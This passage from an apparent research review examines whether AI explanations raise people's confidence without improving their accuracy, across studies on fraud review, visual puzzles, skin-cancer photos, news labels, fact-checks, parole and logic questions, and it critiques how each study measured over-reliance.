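Automation bias concerns what people do with a model's advice, so the obvious evidence of it would be how often they followed the advice when it was wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report neither this figure nor any other measure of agreement with the model, in the main text or the appendices. Instead, they looked for automation bias in the gap between confidence and accuracy. Such a gap is a reason to worry about over-reliance, but people can also become more confident in decisions that go against the model.

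An unchanged accuracy rate does not settle the matter either. Take 100 cases in which the model is right in 80 and wrong in 20. These three patterns all produce 82 correct decisions:

| | Followed when right (of 80) | Followed when wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Explanation, more reliance | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Explanation, less reliance | 68 | 6 | 82 |

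Over-reliance rises from 50% to 70% in the second row, which would be strong evidence of automation bias, and falls to 30% in the third. If accuracy stays the same, people who follow more of the model's mistakes must also follow more of its correct predictions. The study's results fit either pattern, as well as no change in over-reliance.

One published result does suggest that people relied on the model. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less accurate people were, and the effect was very large (odds ratio 0.19 for each unit of error). People may have followed the model when it was wrong. But a misleading case could also lead a person and a model to err independently, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in their income task. The result pools cases with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made the problem worse. A regression that let the effect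 of the model's error differ between the two kinds of case would help to show this.

Participants also seem to have noticed some of the model's errors. They were less confident when its score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.80), although nothing on the screen showed them how large the error was. Participants who trusted the model completely would not show this pattern unless its scores revealed its errors, and the regression already adjusts for the model's uncertainty.

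The researchers could test their warning without running another experiment, because they recorded the model's prediction and the person's decision in every review. They have also released the data. The participants saw a risk score instead of a recommendation, so anyone using the data for this test would first have to choose the score above which the model counts as predicting "risk". They could then compare how often people followed wrong predictions, and how often they followed right ones, with and without each kind of explanation.

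Two studies that measured agreement directly did not find that explanations increased it, though neither tested SHAP. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI, with and without explanations about fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them (p = .305). The interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of 2. Their confidence hardly differed either. The agreement rate combines agreement with right and wrong advice, so it could hide a change in over-reliance.

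*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) concerned software that predicts the outcomes of business processes. Feature-importance explanations may have reduced agreement with the AI in the low-accuracy group, which is the opposite of automation bias. No explanation style reliably changed people's confidence.

Overconfidence could also cause harm in fraud review by making analysts less willing to pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague who might catch the fraud. Participants in the 2026 study could not pass payments on. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts were more confident in their decisions with LIME and TreeInterpreter, but they did not ask for help reliably less often. They rarely asked even with the score alone, passing on only about 11 of 500 payments, so the experiment could easily have missed a change.

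## Confidence before the AI's answer, after it and after its explanation

The fraud analysts and other reviewers who saw Shapley explanations rated their confidence only once per case, so their ratings can't show when during a decision their confidence changed. Cohen and colleagues asked people for their confidence several times during each visual puzzle and found that accuracy and confidence rose at different steps.

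### Three answers to each puzzle

The 27 participants were master's students in scientific and technical subjects. Each puzzle was a grid of pictures with one missing. Participants had to work out the grid's rule and choose the missing picture from eight options. They earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the AI's answers and wrote a few lines about its logic for each. In the other, the answers came from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the explanation was a heat map. To make the map, the researchers blanked out one small square of each picture at a time and recorded how much the network's score for its chosen answer changed.

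| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose significantly after participants saw the AI's answer (p < .001) but not after they saw the explanation (p = .960). Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation (p = .010).

Between the first and last columns, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points and confidence by 0.15. The middle column shows that accuracy rose after people saw the AI's answer but before they saw its explanation, while confidence rose after they saw the explanation. Without that column, a reader could easily conclude that the AI and its explanation together made people more accurate, and that people were right to feel surer.

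This design still doesn't fully isolate the explanation's effect because, as in the sonographers' experiment, no group took a third look without an explanation. The 0.20-point rise in confidence could therefore come from thinking for longer. A quarter of the rise only restores the confidence lost at the second step.

The averages also combine two kinds of explanation. Separate averages would not show which kind had more effect, because each came with a different AI. Neither kind was SHAP, and even the heat map does not divide the prediction into shares that add up, as SHAP does.

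### A sample full of disagreements

Each block ended when the participant had disagreed with the AI four times, or after eight puzzles. This rule gave the researchers plenty of disagreements to study, but it makes the results harder to compare with everyday use of an AI.

Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 76% accurate in the past, and they point out that participants' own accuracy stayed well below that. The 76% roughly summarized DCNet's 87.9% accuracy on a standard test and Claude's 62.5% on the 16 puzzles. But a follow-up analysis covers 206 decisions, apparently all cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and the published percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of them. Participants were 50% accurate on these decisions, and would have been 52% accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

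In the same analysis, the number of correct answers after the explanation fell from 70 to 67 out of 108 where the AI was right and stayed at 33 out of 98 where it was wrong. On balance, explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, although individual gains and losses may have cancelled out. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

When people disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to end with its answer if they had been more confident in their own. After the second step, 81.8% of decisions made with the lowest initial confidence rating ended with the AI's answer, compared with 35.9% of those made with the highest. The odds ratio for each additional point of confidence was 0.58 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75).

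The regression adjusted for whether the first answer and the AI's answer were correct, so being right more often should not explain why confident people resisted more. It did not distinguish whether a person resists more on the puzzles they feel sure about or whether people who feel sure about everything are harder to persuade. An explanation that raises someone's confidence before they receive conflicting advice would make them more resistant only in the first case.

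As with the fraud analysts, it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. Cohen and colleagues have released each participant's responses, so other researchers could check whether confidence rose more when the final answer was right.

### Agreement, switching and holding firm

Average confidence can stay the same while individual ratings move in opposite directions. In Cao and colleagues' skin-cancer task, 50 people without medical training judged 15 photographs and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the AI's answer. Three of the four groups also saw how certain the AI was, but nobody saw an explanation.

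When the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, confidence rose by an average of 14.0 points. When it disagreed, confidence fell by 2.2 points if the participant switched and fell further if they kept their own answer, a significant difference (p = .003).

People who switched answers changed their minds considerably, even though their confidence fell only slightly. Suppose someone is 65% sure that a mole is cancerous, switches, and is then 63% sure that it is benign. Their confidence shift is only −2 points, but the probability they give to cancer has fallen from 65% to 37%. Someone who keeps the answer "cancer" and goes from 65% to 55% has a shift of −10 points but has changed their view much less. Studies should therefore report confidence shifts separately for people who switched and people who did not, as Cao and colleagues did.

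Greater confidence after agreement was reasonable on average. The published counts imply that people and the AI agreed in 375 of 750 cases and that both were right in 311 of these (83%), whereas people's first answers were right only 53% of the time overall. In the other 375 cases, the AI was right 289 times, so people who switched to the AI's answer also had reason to be more confident than before. Their confidence did not rise, perhaps because they received no feedback and could not see how often the AI was right.

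In the 64 cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, their agreement was misleading. The person sees the AI give the same answer, and an explanation might reassure them further by giving reasons for the shared mistake. An experiment on SHAP that recorded only whether people changed their answers would not detect this, because the answer stays the same.

The average change in confidence also depends on how often people agree with the AI. Suppose that agreement raises confidence by 14 points and disagreement lowers it by 6. Average confidence then rises by 4 points if people agree with the AI half the time, but stays the same if they agree only 30% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' stopping rule ensured a high share of disagreements, which may be why the AI's answer seemed to have so little effect on confidence.

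### News labels, fact-checks and parole

In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), confidence rose in every condition after people saw a language model's answer and explanation. The 124 participants each read the headlines and short excerpts of three news articles, labelled each article's political leaning as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw each article again with the model's label and explanation, and could revise their answer and rating. Half saw a one-sentence explanation and half saw three points.

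Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75. The increase was almost the same when the AI's label matched the usual leaning of the article's publisher (0.46 points) as when it didn't (0.45). The publisher's leaning is a conventional standard, and readers can reasonably disagree about an article, but it is the nearest thing to a right answer in this task. When the AI's label differed from the publisher's leaning, participants' agreement with that leaning fell from 26% to 18%, while their confidence rose.

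Among people who had disagreed with the AI, those who saw the longer, three-point explanation changed 32 of 76 answers (42%) to the AI's label, compared with 10 of 68 (15%) for those who saw one sentence. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was 4.37, with a wide 95% interval of 1.62 to 11.79. The two groups' confidence rose by about the same amount (adjusted difference −0.02, interval −0.25 to 0.20), so an explanation can apparently change more answers without raising confidence more.

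Explanation length may not account for all of the difference in switching, because the two versions were generated separately and the AI labelled 8 of the 60 articles differently in them. The difference remained when those 8 articles were excluded.

Nobody saw the AI's label without an explanation, so the rise in confidence could come from the label, the explanation or reading the article again. People's initial answers matched the AI's in 61% of cases. If seeing the AI agree raised their confidence as much as it did for the people judging moles, that could explain much of the rise even if nobody read the explanations.

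Two other experiments found no reliable difference in confidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's true-or-false verdict and its level of certainty. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment as a chapter, so the two reports count as one result.

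Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, without recording an initial judgement. The type of explanation had no reliable effect on how often they used the verdict. They used it 54% of the time without reasons, 58% with reasons for the verdict and 52% with reasons for the uncertainty.

All three groups could open two documents that the model had used as evidence. People who got no written reasons opened both in 83% of cases, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. They seem to have made up for the missing explanation by reading more, which may have reduced the differences between the groups. The result therefore does not show how an explanation affects confidence when people have nothing else to read.

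In the parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, people made decisions both alone and with the AI's recommendation, which came with or without an explanation. The explanation was a chart of how much each feature supposedly contributed to the AI's ethnic bias. The chart resembled a feature attribution, but it explained the whole model's bias rather than the recommendation for one person. Its values were made up using a random-number generator.

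The recommendations were also simulated and were right half the time by design, so participants had little reason to feel surer after seeing one. Their confidence scores were almost identical under the three conditions, differing by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Task | What was added | Confidence without it | Confidence with it | Same case rated again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's answer | 3.66 | 3.61 | Yes |
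| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 3.61 | 3.81 | Yes |
| News labels | AI's label and explanation | 5.29 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Parole | AI's recommendation | 16.60 | 16.36 | No |
| Parole | Chart of AI's bias | 16.36 | 16.46 | No |

The confidence scales differ, so only the direction of each change can be compared. In these studies, confidence rose only where people returned to a case they had already judged, perhaps because a second or third look is reassuring in itself. But people solving the puzzles also took a second look when they saw the AI's answer, and their confidence did not rise. The many disagreements at that step could have cancelled out any reassurance, so it is still unclear whether another look raises confidence by itself.

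### Can people check the answer?

An explanation that makes people more confident is useful only if it also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with this only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

The paper's main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and someone has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, they must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes seconds even if finding the route would take minutes. A route that crosses no walls confirms the AI's answer, but one that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, since the maze may still have another route to the exit.

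Feature attributions usually don't let readers check the AI's answer, because they show what influenced the model, not whether it is right. Readers may feel reassured by familiar reasons and explain away odd ones. Fok and Weld allow one exception, when an attribution reveals that the model relied on something it plainly should not have.

To support the argument, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI performed better than either people or the AI alone. Neither was true in 21 results, including those from the SHAP experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Weerts and colleagues, and both were true in five. In the remaining three, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they also did so when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

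Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which weakens the seemingly perfect match. They also describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. This is sensible, but it makes their argument hard to refute, because one can always say that an unhelpful explanation was too hard to check. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the explanations before the experiment.

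Fok and Weld deliberately leave confidence out of their argument. An explanation that nobody can check could still make people more confident, which is one way to interpret the third step of the puzzle experiment. If people could check the answer, their confidence should rise when it is right and fall when it is wrong. These changes might cancel out, so an unchanged average would not mean that the explanation had failed.

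### Logic questions

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives the argument a better test, because the answer to a logic question follows from the text in front of the reader. They gave 80 students ten multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of them. Each student saw one of four kinds of support, with 20 students in each group:

| Support | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
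|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Of the gain of 24 percentage points over seeing the AI's answer alone, about 16 came from questions where the AI was right and 8 from questions where it was wrong. Persuasion alone could not have produced the 72.5% accuracy, because students who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

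The evidence for better error correction is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. It comes from only four questions, on which students who read the language model's explanations gave 38 right answers out of 80, compared with 22 in the group that saw only the AI's answer. The paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Even with the explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's errors. The study had no group without AI, so we don't know how well students would have done by themselves.

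The language model's explanations may have helped so much more than the experts' because the researchers' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four answer choices and say how it related to the argument. If students saw all four comments, they could compare the AI's choice with the alternatives and notice when the case for another option was stronger. Warren and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which an AI sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one.

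The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They took the reasons for right answers from a published study guide and wrote their own explanations for the wrong options, which the guide did not cover, in the same tone and at a similar length. Readers therefore could not have used style to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Fok and Weld had already classed these explanations as not allowing verification, and the small gain here fits that judgement. But the two kinds of text differed in author, content and perhaps the number of options they covered, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

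The puzzle results fit the argument less well. A written explanation might say that the number of shapes increases by one along each row, which a reader can check against the grid. But in a separate experiment with 100 students, adding written explanations to the AI's answer did not reliably improve accuracy. Students who read them answered correctly 84.2% of the time when the AI was right, but only 16.2% of the time when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes effort. The explanations may also have been poor, since Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes and needed the numbers in its prompt.

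People shown a SHAP chart usually cannot work out the correct answer from the case in front of them. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, but a loan file does not show whether the applicant will repay. The chart could still help a loan officer decide what to check first, such as whether the bank recorded a missed payment correctly. Participants who judge census records on a screen cannot make such checks, so experiments like those by Zhang and colleagues and Weerts and colleagues could not have detected this benefit.
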